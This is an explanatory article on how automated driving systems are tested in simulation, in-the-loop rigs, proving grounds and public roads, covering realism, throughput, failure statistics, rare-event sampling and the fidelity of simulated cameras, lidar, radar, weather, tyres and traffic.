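# Simulation, Proving Grounds and Public Roads in Automated Vehicle Testing: Realism, Safety and Throughput

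## What is tested, and in which kinds of environment?

Automated vehicle testing checks whether a self-driving vehicle drives safely. Engineers test in computer simulation, on closed proving grounds, on public roads and in set-ups that combine these. Simulation is safe and can run many tests at once, but it only approximates the road. Tests with real vehicles are more realistic, but they are slow and expensive, and there are limits to how dangerous they may be. Engineers also choose whether to test the production vehicle or a simpler stand-in, such as a software model or a prototype.

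### The automated driving system

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the European Commission's rules for approving driverless vehicles, defines an automated driving system (ADS) as hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis within a specific operational design domain (ODD). The ODD is the conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. A driverless shuttle's ODD might be one fixed route in daylight.

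*A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical ADS as a chain. Cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and satellite positioning collect data. Localisation software works out where the car is, using a detailed map. Perception software identifies road users, signs and obstacles, and prediction software estimates where the moving ones will go. Planning software computes a path for the next few seconds, and control software turns that path into commands for the steering, accelerator and brakes. An early error can affect every later step, so if perception misses a pedestrian, the planned path won't account for that person. Some newer designs replace part or all of the chain with a learned model that goes from sensor data to driving commands.

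### Scenario, run and verdict

*Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results* (Steimle, Weber and Maurer, 2021) describes a test case as a scenario plus at least one evaluation criterion. A scenario describes the road, the conditions and the other road users over time, and can be written at three levels of detail. A functional scenario uses words, such as "a pedestrian crosses in front of the car". A logical scenario adds ranges, such as a car speed between 10 and 60 km/h. A concrete scenario fixes every value and is the version engineers run.

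A pedestrian crossing the road is a standard test case, specified by Euro NCAP, the European body that rates new cars for safety, in its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026). In the basic version, an adult-sized dummy walks out from the near side of the road at 5 km/h while the car approaches at 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 or 60 km/h. The laboratory times the dummy so that a car that did not react would hit it at a point 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90% of the way across the car's front. Each pairing of speed and impact point has a daytime and a night-time version, which makes 60 cases. In other versions, an adult runs from the far side at 8 km/h, or a child comes out from behind parked vehicles.

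Small changes to these parameters matter because the timing is tight. A pedestrian walking at 5 km/h needs about 1.3 seconds to cross the path of a car 1.8 metres wide, and in that time a car at 40 km/h covers 14 metres. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) includes a variant in which the same pedestrian walks at 8 km/h, which cuts the crossing time to 0.8 seconds.

Euro NCAP uses these scenarios to rate automatic emergency braking, a driver-assistance function that intervenes when a collision is near, rather than a complete ADS. The European Commission also requires tests in which a driverless vehicle must avoid a pedestrian target crossing its lane at the same 5 km/h, if that situation falls within the ODD.

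A run is one execution of a concrete scenario. It produces measurements, and whether the run passes or fails depends on whether they meet the criterion. Euro NCAP, for instance, records the car's speed when a virtual line around its front meets a virtual box around the dummy. Any such contact is a fail if the criterion is "no contact", but the same run could pass if the criterion allowed contact below 10 km/h. Steimle and colleagues point out that collecting the data for a criterion may require extra hardware or software in the set-up, which can disturb the run.

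### Closed loop and replay

In a closed-loop test, the vehicle's actions change what it senses next. If the ADS brakes, the car slows, a pedestrian ahead grows more slowly in the camera image, and the ADS uses that image to make its next decision. In an open-loop test, the system receives a fixed input, often a recording of an earlier drive, and its outputs don't change that input.

Suppose a human driver made the recording and braked late for a pedestrian. The ADS may command the brakes a second earlier, but the recorded images will still show the view from a car travelling at full speed. Zhong and colleagues note that simulations built on recorded data quickly become unrealistic once the car departs from its recorded path. Replay can still test narrower questions, such as whether the perception software finds the pedestrian in every frame, but it can't show whether the car would have stopped.

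### From model to public road

The six main test set-ups range roughly from all-virtual to all-physical. Four have names ending in "in-the-loop". *Standardisation of Vehicle Simulation Interfaces for VTE* (Cieszynski, 2024) explains that this phrase means engineers have placed some component of the product inside a simulation. The European Commission's rules define these four set-ups and the proving ground, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules without changing these definitions.

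In model-in-the-loop testing, the driving logic is still a computational model, running on an ordinary computer in a simulated environment. The production code may not exist yet. Software-in-the-loop testing also runs on general-purpose computers, but it uses executable code, which can be very close to the final version. To test the response to the crossing pedestrian, an engineer might load a street into CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, place a virtual pedestrian at the kerb and connect the driving software to a virtual car with virtual cameras.

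In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the final software runs on the electronic control unit (ECU), the on-board computer meant for the car. The ECU sits on a laboratory bench, and a simulator supplies its inputs and receives its outputs. For example, the ECU receives images of a simulated pedestrian and sends commands to simulated brakes. The test is closed loop if the ECU's outputs feed back into the simulation and open loop if they do not.

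Vehicle-in-the-loop testing puts a real vehicle, on a test bed or a track, in partly or wholly virtual surroundings. For example, a car on an empty track can brake hard from 40 km/h for a simulated pedestrian added to its sensor data.

A proving ground is a physical test facility closed to traffic. The car is real, but much of what surrounds it is a prop. Steimle and colleagues call such props "emulated" because they are neither the real thing nor a computer model of it. Their examples are a balloon car, artificially generated rain and a robot that turns the steering wheel; a pedestrian dummy also fits the description. Props also limit which scenarios can be tested. Euro NCAP leaves every head-on scenario out of its laboratories' regular track runs because of the target platforms' limitations and the risk of damage.

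On a public road, the vehicle drives in ordinary traffic among real pedestrians, and the test team doesn't choose when they step into the road.

### Two axes of realism

That list combines two scales from artificial to real, one for the test environment and one for the system under test. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) rate them separately in *Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD*. Environment fidelity is how closely the road, the weather and the other road users reproduce the real-world properties that matter for a given test. The system under test is the part or version of the ADS that the test exercises, and its rating depends on the abstraction gap, which is how far it is from the production implementation.

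The realism of the tested system and that of its environment can vary independently, as two set-ups from Steimle and colleagues show. On a hardware bench, the production control unit runs the production software, while the camera, the radar, the motion of the car and everything outside it are simulated. On a proving ground, the track, the weather and the other vehicle are real, but the control unit sits in an earlier car with pre-production sensors because the intended car and sensors aren't available yet. If that prototype stops for a pedestrian dummy, this doesn't prove that the production car will also stop with its own brakes and camera.

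Research groups also use scaled-down cars such as DonkeyCar and F1TENTH. These have real sensors, computers and motors, but a physical run with one does not establish how a full-size vehicle would behave.

The fidelity required depends on the test. The bench just described can model the car's motion in two ways. The single-track model merges the left and right wheels of each axle into one, while the more complex double-track model keeps them separate. The single-track model may be adequate when the car brakes in a straight line for the pedestrian but inadequate when it swerves.

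### Six components

A finer description comes from Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, who divide a test set-up into six components and ask of each whether it is simulated or real. They use "scenario" in a narrower sense than usual, for the road and the environmental conditions only, and list other road users separately as "actors". For the crossing pedestrian, typical set-ups look like this:

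| Component | Software-in-the-loop | Hardware-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop on a track | Proving ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario (road, weather, light) | Simulated | Simulated | Real, sometimes with virtual additions | Real |
| Actors (the pedestrian) | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Dummy |
| Perception (sensing and the data it delivers) | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated, or real data with a virtual pedestrian added | Real |
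| Localisation (position and state of the car) | Simulated | Simulated | Real | Real |
| Actuation (steering, brakes, vehicle motion) | Simulated | Simulated | Real | Real |
| ECU and driving software | Real software on an ordinary computer | Production unit | Unit in the vehicle | Unit in the vehicle |

"Simulated" and "real" usually describe parts of a test rather than the whole test. The name of a set-up doesn't always show which parts are simulated. The research platforms AD-VILS and Sim-on-Wheels both put a real car among virtual traffic, but AD-VILS uses simulated perception inputs and Sim-on-Wheels uses the car's real sensors. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues classified, 48 used simulated content throughout and three used real content throughout, while the rest combined or omitted components in many ways. Recorded camera images count as real perception, so a test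 can include real content even when no car moves.

### How the set-ups compare

The choice of test environment depends on hazard mitigation and throughput as well as realism. Hazard mitigation is how well a set-up prevents a failed test from harming people or property. Throughput is the number of tests completed per unit of time, including tests run in parallel. Skoglund and colleagues rate typical virtual, in-the-loop and proving-ground set-ups on these points, and the table uses their ratings where they exist. The entries for vehicle-in-the-loop testing and public roads, and the whole column on control over conditions, are inferences from how each set-up works.

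| Set-up | Environment realism | Closeness to production system | Hazard mitigation | Throughput | Control over conditions | Scenario complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | Low | Low | High | High | High | High |
| Software-in-the-loop | Low to medium | Low to medium | High | High | High | High |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Low | High | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed | Usually high | Medium to high | Low | Medium to high | Medium to high |
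| Proving ground | High | Usually high | Low | Low | Medium | Limited |
| Public road | Highest | Usually high | Lowest | Low | Low | High, but not chosen |

These are coarse grades for typical cases, and Skoglund and colleagues call their own scheme preliminary. Proving grounds are graded "high" for closeness to production, for example, but a prototype tested on one would rate lower. A proving-ground run at walking pace with a foam dummy is far less dangerous than one at motorway speed.

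A simulator must connect to the ADS to deliver sensor data and collect commands, so the tester needs access to the system's internals. On a proving ground, a laboratory can test a car as the customer would buy it.

### Missed failures and false alarms

The more realistic set-ups are slow, so engineers run many tests in a faster environment and use the verdicts to predict those in a more realistic one, called the reference environment. The reality gap is the difference between what happens in a simulated test and in the corresponding real one. It can come from unrealistic images, a poor model of the brakes, or an abstraction gap in the system under test.

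The prediction can be wrong in two ways. In a missed failure, which Lambertenghi and colleagues describe as "false confidence", the test passes in the cheaper environment but fails in the reference environment. In a false alarm, it fails in the cheaper environment but passes in the reference environment.

A small error in a simulator's braking model can change the result of a test. A car travelling at speed *v* that brakes with constant deceleration *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. At 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second, that is 6.9 metres if the brakes achieve 9 m/s² and 7.7 metres if they achieve 8 m/s². Suppose the simulator assumes 9, the real car manages 8, and braking starts 7.3 metres before a pedestrian. The simulated car stops 40 centimetres short and passes the test, but the real car hits the pedestrian at about 9 km/h, so the simulation has missed a failure. If the two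 values are swapped, the simulation reports a collision that the real car avoids, and engineers may spend weeks looking for a defect that exists only in the simulator.

The same error in the brake model does not change the test result if braking starts 12 metres away, because both cars stop in time. It can change the result only when the test is close to the boundary between pass and fail.

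## Why can simulation run so many dangerous tests?

A simulated collision harms nobody and damages nothing, so engineers can run a scenario that they expect the car to fail, then reset it and run it again. A failure on a public road can kill someone, and *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars*, from the think tank Brookings, recounts how a self-driving Uber car hit and killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road near Phoenix, Arizona, in 2018.

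Kolly (2024) writes in *Advancing the Use of Simulation in ADS Safety Assurance* that simulation also allows scenarios that are too risky or complicated to stage physically, and makes tests easier to repeat exactly. Kolly works for MITRE, a US non-profit that offers its own simulator for this purpose.

### Finding the boundary between pass and fail

Simulated crashes cause no injuries or damage, so engineers can make a test harder until the car fails and find the limit of what it can handle. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van while the car approaches at 40 km/h. The car travels 3.3 metres in the 0.3 seconds the ADS takes to react, then needs another 6.9 metres to stop. It avoids the pedestrian only if it is at least 10.2 metres away when they appear.

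Engineers can't usually calculate that distance in advance for a complex ADS, but they can find it by repeatedly halving a range. They start with 0 to 20 metres and test the midpoint. The car hits the pedestrian at 10 metres, so they next test 15 metres, the midpoint of the remaining range. The car stops, which puts the boundary between 10 and 15 metres. After eight runs, two of which end in a collision, they have narrowed it to between 10.16 and 10.23 metres.

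This shortcut is reliable only if a single distance separates passes from failures. An ADS that sometimes swerves instead of braking might pass at 12 metres, fail at 11 and pass again at 10, so engineers also need to test a spread of distances.

### Tests per day

A simple formula gives the throughput of a simulation:

tests per day = parallel instances × 86,400 ÷ seconds per test

A day has 86,400 seconds, so 1,000 copies of the simulator running at once, at 30 seconds per test, can complete 2.88 million tests a day.

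On a proving ground, the team has to return the car to its starting point, reset the dummy and check the equipment after each run. Assuming all this takes ten minutes, an eight-hour day yields 48 runs, and 2.88 million runs would take 164 years. Published track experiments are small. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports needing about 156 tests at one track and 117 at another for its main results.

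Simulation is fast because a computer can work through ten seconds of driving in less than ten seconds, if the simulation is simple enough, and because many computers can work at once. But Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* that specialised hardware is expensive, that not all simulators can use it, and that moving large datasets to and from the cloud is slow.

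Real hardware removes the first of these gains. A car's electronic control unit runs on its own clock and is designed to receive camera images at a fixed rate. If a simulator sent the images twice as fast, the unit would calculate that the pedestrian was walking at twice the real speed. A ten-second scenario therefore takes ten seconds, and the simulator has to produce every image on time. Running more tests requires building more benches. Awasthi and colleagues describe one such bench, NVIDIA's DRIVE Constellation, which pairs a server that simulates the sensors with one that contains the car's computer. At 30 seconds per test, one bench completes 2,880 tests a day, so matching the 1,000 software instances would take 1,000 benches.

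### How many tests without a failure are enough?

Serious failures are rare, and it takes many tests to show that something is rare. Suppose each test has the same probability *p* of failing, independently of the others. The probability that *n* tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after *n* passes, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 tests without a failure, an engineer can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. If the true rate were 1% or more, 300 straight passes would occur at most 5% of the time.

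The rule applies only to tests drawn at random from the conditions of interest. Passing all 60 cases of Euro NCAP's basic pedestrian crossing doesn't show that a car fails fewer than 5% of real crossings, because those cases are a fixed grid, not a random sample of real crossings.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to road deaths. In 2013 US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, which automated vehicles would have to drive without a death to show that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

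That is the best case, because one death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, the distance over which about 96 deaths would occur at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take 11 billion miles to show with 95% confidence that automated vehicles are 20% safer than humans, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

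The number of test miles needed also depends on which drivers automated vehicles are compared with. Brookings cites an estimate by Philip Koopman, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, that unimpaired drivers travel perhaps 200 million miles between deaths. Showing that automated vehicles match them would take 600 million miles without a death.

### The mileage reached by 2026

Fleets have grown far beyond 100 cars. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. In October, Alphabet's chief executive said Waymo had driven more than 300 million autonomous miles, according to *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 观点新媒体. Waymo has said it drives over 4 million miles a week, a pace at which 275 million miles would take 16 months or less.

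Waymo's published results count fatal and serious-injury crashes together. They imply about three such crashes over this mileage, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance, so the mileage is not the failure-free demonstration that Kalra and Paddock described. The results are strong evidence of fewer serious crashes, but they don't give a separate estimate of the death rate. There is much more data on common events, and Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes that cause any injury.

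The calculation also assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same, as the software-reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini notes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025. Waymo has expanded its service over time, and its comparison with human drivers covers surface streets, so a low crash rate there can't establish how the same cars handle construction zones on freeways. In November 2026, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the US after repeated incidents in such zones led California regulators to intervene, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

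Strictly speaking, the count of test miles starts again with each new software version. Engineers can rerun simulated tests after every change, but driving 275 million simulated miles at 25 miles per hour takes 11 million hours, or 15 months for 1,000 simulators running in real time.

### The number of combinations

Testing scenarios one by one is faster than simulating ordinary driving, but the number of scenarios grows quickly as parameters are added. The table starts with the 60 cases of Euro NCAP's basic crossing and adds parameters, each with an invented but modest number of values. It assumes 1,000 simulators that each take 30 seconds per test, and a track that completes 48 runs a day, every day of the year.

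| Parameter added | Values | Total combinations | Time in simulation | Time on a track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic crossing | – | 60 | 30 seconds | 1.25 days |
| Pedestrian's speed | 5 | 300 | 30 seconds | 6 days |
| Road grip | 5 | 1,500 | 1 minute | 1 month |
| Position of a parked van | 10 | 15,000 | 7.5 minutes | 10 months |
| Colour of clothing | 10 | 150,000 | 75 minutes | 9 years |
| Speed of an oncoming car | 10 | 1.5 million | 12.5 hours | 86 years |
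| Distance of the oncoming car | 10 | 15 million | 5 days | 856 years |

Two more parameters with ten values each would increase the simulation time to 1.4 years. A full grid is therefore impractical for any scenario with many parameters, and most runs would be uninformative because the car would pass easily.

### Searching for failures

Search-based testing uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next one. This requires measuring how dangerous each run was, as well as whether the car passed. If the car stops three metres short of the pedestrian in one run and half a metre short in another, settings close to those of the second run are more likely to produce a collision.

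Awasthi and colleagues searched for dangerous scenarios using Bayesian optimisation. They first ran a small set of scenarios spread across the parameter ranges and scored how dangerous each one was. They then fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score of any untested scenario and the uncertainty of that prediction. From this model they drew a random curve of scores consistent with the results so far, simulated the scenario where the curve was highest, and updated the model with the result. Repeating these steps directs runs towards scenarios that look dangerous, while the randomness sends some to regions the search has barely explored.

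The group tested path-planning software on a simulated two-lane highway with slower traffic ahead. The search found the clusters of failures, such as the car leaving the road, with 10 to 100 times fewer simulations than a full grid. But the group had already run the full grid, so they could stop the search once it had found a failure in every known cluster. An engineer testing a new system doesn't know the clusters in advance and can't be sure that the search has found them all.

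Because search deliberately looks for dangerous scenarios, the share of its runs that end in a crash is also a poor estimate of the crash rate on the road.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling also makes dangerous situations more common than they are in traffic, but it corrects for this afterwards. Each crash counts in proportion to how likely its scenario is in real traffic, divided by how likely it was in the test:

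weight = probability in traffic ÷ probability in the test

Suppose a pedestrian steps out late in one of every 10,000 encounters, and the car can crash only in those cases. Engineers run 1,000 tests and make the pedestrian step out late in half of them. Each late test has a weight of (1/10,000) ÷ (1/2), or 1/5,000. If 100 tests end in a crash, the estimated crash rate is 100 × (1/5,000) ÷ 1,000, or one crash per 50,000 encounters. Without importance sampling, engineers would need about five million encounters to see 100 crashes.

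The method has two requirements. Every situation that can cause a crash must have some chance of appearing in the tests, or the estimate will leave it out. Engineers must also know how common each situation is in traffic, because an error in the 1 in 10,000 figure would carry directly into the estimate.

### Dense reinforcement learning

Importance sampling becomes harder when several vehicles interact over time. The weight of a run is the product of the weights of every decision by every surrounding vehicle, and there may be hundreds of decisions. These products vary enormously from run to run, so a handful of runs can dominate the estimate.

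Feng and colleagues reduced this problem by changing the traffic as little as possible. The surrounding vehicles drive as human drivers do in recorded data, except at selected moments, when the most threatening one may make a dangerous move such as cutting in. A neural network sets the probability of that move. The group trained the network by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a numerical reward, which was higher for choices that made the crash-rate estimate more precise.

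Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at a related task, provoking as many crashes as possible, because almost all the training data came from uneventful driving. The group's "dense" version discards the moments when no crash is near and joins the rest together. It keeps moments such as a driver running a red light, an example given by Mcity, the University of Michigan test facility where the group ran some of its experiments. In the crash-provoking task, the method removed 99.3% of the time steps, and the network then learned successfully.

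The table compares how many tests are needed in traffic that behaves naturally and in the trained traffic to bring the margin of error in the crash rate down to 30%.

| Setting | Tests in natural traffic | Tests in trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Urban roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
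| Real car on a highway track, virtual traffic | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban track, virtual traffic | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

With 1,000 simulators at 30 seconds per test, the testing in the first row would take 46 minutes instead of 66 days. The large track figures need more caution, since nobody drove 25 million track tests for comparison. The group did run the comparison for the 400-metre highway, with 234 million simulated tests in natural traffic. Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in the trained traffic, but the two estimates of the crash rate agreed after weighting.

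Awasthi and colleagues object that adversarial traffic is inefficient during development because engineers have to retrain it whenever the driving software changes. Feng and colleagues offer some evidence against this. They tested a second driving model without retraining the traffic and still needed about 1,000 times fewer tests. But two driving models are a small sample, and the experiments varied only the road layout and the movement of other vehicles, not other conditions such as weather.

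### How much do developers simulate?

Developers usually report simulation in miles. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) mentions millions of road miles a week and "tens of billions in simulation". It doesn't make clear whether the simulation figure is weekly or a running total, but either way Waymo simulates far more than it drives.

Baidu, which runs a robotaxi service in China, presented a simulator called Apollo World in November 2026. A generative model produces its camera images and lidar data, and several virtual cars can drive in it at once. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *AI开始教AI开车！无人驾驶的下一场竞赛，在虚拟世界打响* (2026) that industry analysts estimate it can simulate up to 100,000 km of driving a day, about as much as one real test car covers in three years. Waymo's real fleet covers about nine times that daily distance.

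However, distance is a poor measure of what a simulator contributes. As 机器之心 notes, a car can drive hundreds of thousands of kilometres through ordinary traffic without encountering the interaction engineers want to study. A simulator can start every run a few seconds before that interaction.

### What more runs cannot fix

More runs reduce sampling error, the uncertainty from testing only a limited number of cases, but cutting the margin of error from 30% to 3% takes 100 times as many runs. More runs don't reduce errors in the simulator itself. Kolly warns that simulation results are only as good as their inputs, and lists unvalidated physical behaviour and unrealistic scenarios among the reasons results may be unusable.

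If 2.88 million randomly drawn tests ran in a day without a failure, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about one in a million, but only in the simulated world. If the simulator overestimates how well the car brakes, every test contains the same mistake.

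## Where does a simulated road differ from a real one?

A simulator replaces each part of a real drive with a model, and every model leaves something out. The modelled parts include the brakes, the light that reaches the cameras, the laser pulses and radio waves that return to the car, the grip of the tyres and the decisions of other road users. Research has covered these parts unevenly. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues classified, 109 address scenarios and other road users and 105 address perception, but only 37 address the vehicle's own motion.

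### Camera images

A camera image depends on how light travels as well as on what is in the scene. Sunlight bounces off several surfaces before it reaches the lens, and wet asphalt reflects headlights. Lens distortion, flare and dirt on the glass also change the image. Many cameras read the image out row by row, and software sets the exposure, removes noise and sharpens edges.

A simulator that skips these later steps produces images that are too clean. When a real car leaves a tunnel, the camera takes a moment to adjust its exposure, and a pedestrian just outside may be too overexposed to see for several frames. A simulator that gives every frame perfect exposure never produces those frames.

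*Accurate Localization of Road Traffic Objects on the Road Plane* (2026) tested detectors on 500 real images from roadside cameras, scoring the overlap between their boxes and the correct ones from 0 to 1. A detector trained on everyday photographs averaged 0.80. The same type of detector trained on 4,748 images from the CARLA simulator averaged 0.54, even though CARLA's geometry is realistic. This result is evidence about training rather than testing, but a detector trained on real images meets the same difference in appearance when engineers test it in CARLA.

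### Why detail costs computing time

Ray tracing follows the paths of individual light rays, so it can reproduce reflections, soft shadows and blur. A camera with 1920 × 1080 pixels and 30 frames per second produces about 62 million pixels a second. If the simulator traces 100 rays for each pixel and follows each ray across four surfaces, it has to calculate about 25 billion ray segments for one second of driving, or about 200 billion with eight cameras.

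Grant (2024), in *Can virtual testing meet robust validation requirements?*, reports that the ray tracer sold by the simulation company rFpro requires moving away from real-time simulation. That reduces throughput. If a ten-second scenario takes 100 seconds to compute instead of 30, 1,000 simulators complete 864,000 tests a day instead of 2.88 million. A hardware bench can't run slower than real time, so it needs simpler images or faster computers.

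Detail can also be missing for commercial reasons. Marc Pajon, a consultant who used to run testing and measurement technologies at Renault, told Grant that sensor suppliers remove detail from the virtual models they share to protect their intellectual property.

### Lidar

A basic lidar simulator sends out straight rays and records a point wherever a ray first hits a surface. A real lidar sends out a pulse of light and records a point only if enough of it comes back. *Towards Zero Domain Gap* (Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard equation, in which the returning power falls with the fourth power of distance for a target of fixed cross-section, so doubling the distance cuts the return to a sixteenth. Dark materials and surfaces at a shallow angle weaken it further, so a distant pedestrian in a dark coat may produce few points or none.

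In CARLA's default lidar, a ray that hits an object always produces a point, according to *Synth It Like KITTI* (2025). CARLA can weaken the signal with distance and drop some points, but *MirrorGuard* (2026) notes that it has no calibrated reflectivity. Dropping points at random from every object would not reproduce the behavior of a real sensor, which can lose the points on a dark coat but keep those on a white van beside it.

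A real pulse can also return more than once, because part of it may bounce off a leaf or a window while the rest continues to the object behind. Other pulses bounce between shiny surfaces and produce points where nothing exists. Movement also distorts the result, because a spinning lidar takes about 0.1 seconds to complete a scan. If an oncoming car at 30 m/s fills a tenth of that scan, it moves 30 centimetres while the lidar measures it, so its shape comes out stretched or compressed.

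Manivasagam and colleagues, most of whom worked at the self-driving company Waabi, rebuilt recorded scenes in simulation to find out which of these effects matter. They used the real recordings to correct the simulated points one effect at a time, and ran the same driving software on each version. Motion blur, multiple returns, material reflectance and the exact shape of other vehicles were among the effects that mattered most. In one scene, leaving out the multiple returns made the object detector fail, and the software then planned an unsafe path.

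A simpler error comes from copying a sensor's datasheet into the simulator. In *A Lightweight Method for Validating Simulated LiDAR Configurations*, Degenstein, Spengler and colleagues (2026) used a 128-beam lidar on the roof of a parked car and counted the laser points that landed on a pedestrian, and separately on a vehicle, at each distance as they moved away. They then repeated the scenes in CARLA. The datasheet gives 128 beams across 40 degrees, and CARLA spaces them evenly, but the real sensor concentrates 104 of them in a band of about 10 degrees near the horizon. At 50 metres, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall fills about 2 degrees, so about 19 of the real beams would hit the pedestrian but only 6 of the simulated ones.

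The group scored each simulated sensor by subtracting its average relative error in the point count from 1, so a perfect match scores 1.

| Simulated sensor | Pedestrian | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 128 beams, evenly spaced over 40 degrees | 0.213 | 0.267 |
| 104 beams, evenly spaced in the central band | 0.558 | 0.656 |
| 128 beams at their true angles | 0.559 | 0.709 |

The datasheet version had an average error of 79% for the pedestrian. Using the true angles reduced the error to 44%, and Degenstein and colleagues attribute part of what remained to differences between the virtual and real pedestrians. Each score is based on one real run and one simulated run.

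### Radar

Radar measures distance from the travel time of radio waves, which reflect strongly from metal and often take indirect routes, an effect called multipath. Suppose a wave travels 30 metres straight to a car and returns along a 34-metre path off a guardrail. The radar halves the total and reports an object 32 metres away, in the direction of the guardrail. To reproduce multipath, a simulator has to model the surroundings as well as the target.

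*RadarTwin* (2026) compared simulated and real radar signals from a metal reflector indoors. When the simulation contained only the reflector, the simulated signal had essentially no correlation with the real one. Adding the walls, floor and furniture improved the match at every distance, and it helped most when the reflector was far away and its direct return was weak.

Even when a simulation includes the surroundings, its radar can produce far fewer points than a real one. In *Sim2Radar* (2026), the simulated radar produced an average of 251 points per frame, about 12% of the real radar's 2,057. The simulation covered mirror-like reflections and the first scattering of each wave, but left out diffuse scattering, longer chains of reflections and the sensor's own processing. The modelled materials included ceramic tile and plasterboard, which are more common indoors than on a street, so the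 12% figure may not apply to roads.

### Rain and other weather

Rain affects several of a simulator's models at once. Drops scatter and absorb laser light, blur camera images and weaken radar signals slightly. Water also reduces tyre grip, and people drive differently in the rain. If a simulator only adds streaks to the camera image, the virtual car still brakes as if the road were dry.

*REHEARSE-3D* (2025) describes one way of simulating rain in lidar data, which starts with a recording made in dry weather and finds the pulses that never returned. If the model places a detectable raindrop in the path of one of these pulses, it adds a point at the raindrop's position. Spray from the wheels of the car ahead would need a separate model because it forms a cloud that moves with the car.

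Engineers can compare simulated rain with rain from sprinklers, but the sprinklers can be inaccurate too. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements at CARISSMA, a German test facility, where a setting of 50 mm per hour delivered about 31 mm per hour. Intensity alone is also a poor description of rain. In another experiment the paper cites, the number of lidar points on a target fell as artificial rain became heavier, then partly recovered at the heaviest setting, 120 mm per hour. The experimenters attributed the recovery to a change of nozzles, which altered the size and distribution of the drops.

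### Tyres and vehicle motion

Braking and steering share a tyre's limited grip. If the road allows a total acceleration of 9 m/s² and the car brakes at 8 m/s², the grip left for steering is √(9² − 8²), or about 4.1 m/s². In one second the car can move about 2.1 metres sideways. A simulator that limits braking and steering separately would still allow the full 9 m/s² for steering, and its car would move 4.5 metres sideways, enough to clear a pedestrian whom the real car would hit.

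A simple model also applies full braking force at once, while real brakes might need 0.1 seconds to build up pressure. At 40 km/h, a car travels 1.1 metres in that time.

Engineers can measure such errors by running the same software in simulation and in reality. Xia and colleagues describe an experiment in which Daza and colleagues had one planning and control system follow a path on a real road and in the CARLA simulator. Daza's team compared the steering angle, the distance from the intended path, the sideways acceleration and the jerk, which is how quickly acceleration changes.

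### Other road users

The simplest source of realistic traffic is a recording, but recorded traffic doesn't react to the test car. Suppose a recorded car is 12 metres behind the test car, both at 50 km/h. The ADS brakes at 6 m/s² for a pedestrian, which the human driver in the recording didn't do. The recorded car keeps its speed and hits the test car two seconds later. A real driver would probably have braked, so the collision is a false alarm.

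Simulated drivers who react can cause the opposite error, a missed failure. If they always brake for a car that cuts in, a dangerous lane change looks safe. Simple rules produce drivers who are too consistent, so some developers train traffic models, such as Neural NDE, on recorded human driving. Xia and colleagues explain that Neural NDE's developers required the simulated traffic to match real traffic in speeds, following distances, yielding, near misses, and the rate, type and severity of crashes.

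Matching those statistics is a demanding test, but the recordings mostly show how people respond to other people. An ADS may stop where no human driver would, and the recordings contain few examples of how the following driver reacts.

### Events nobody modelled

A simulator reproduces only the physical effects that its models include. *MirrorGuard* studies an attack in which someone places a mirror to deflect lidar pulses, which makes the lidar report objects where there are none. The CARLA simulator treats every surface as matt, so its lidar never receives a mirror reflection. Even millions of tests with different mirror positions in standard CARLA would not produce a phantom object. To reproduce the attack, the project had to add a second virtual lidar at the mirror image of the first one's position.

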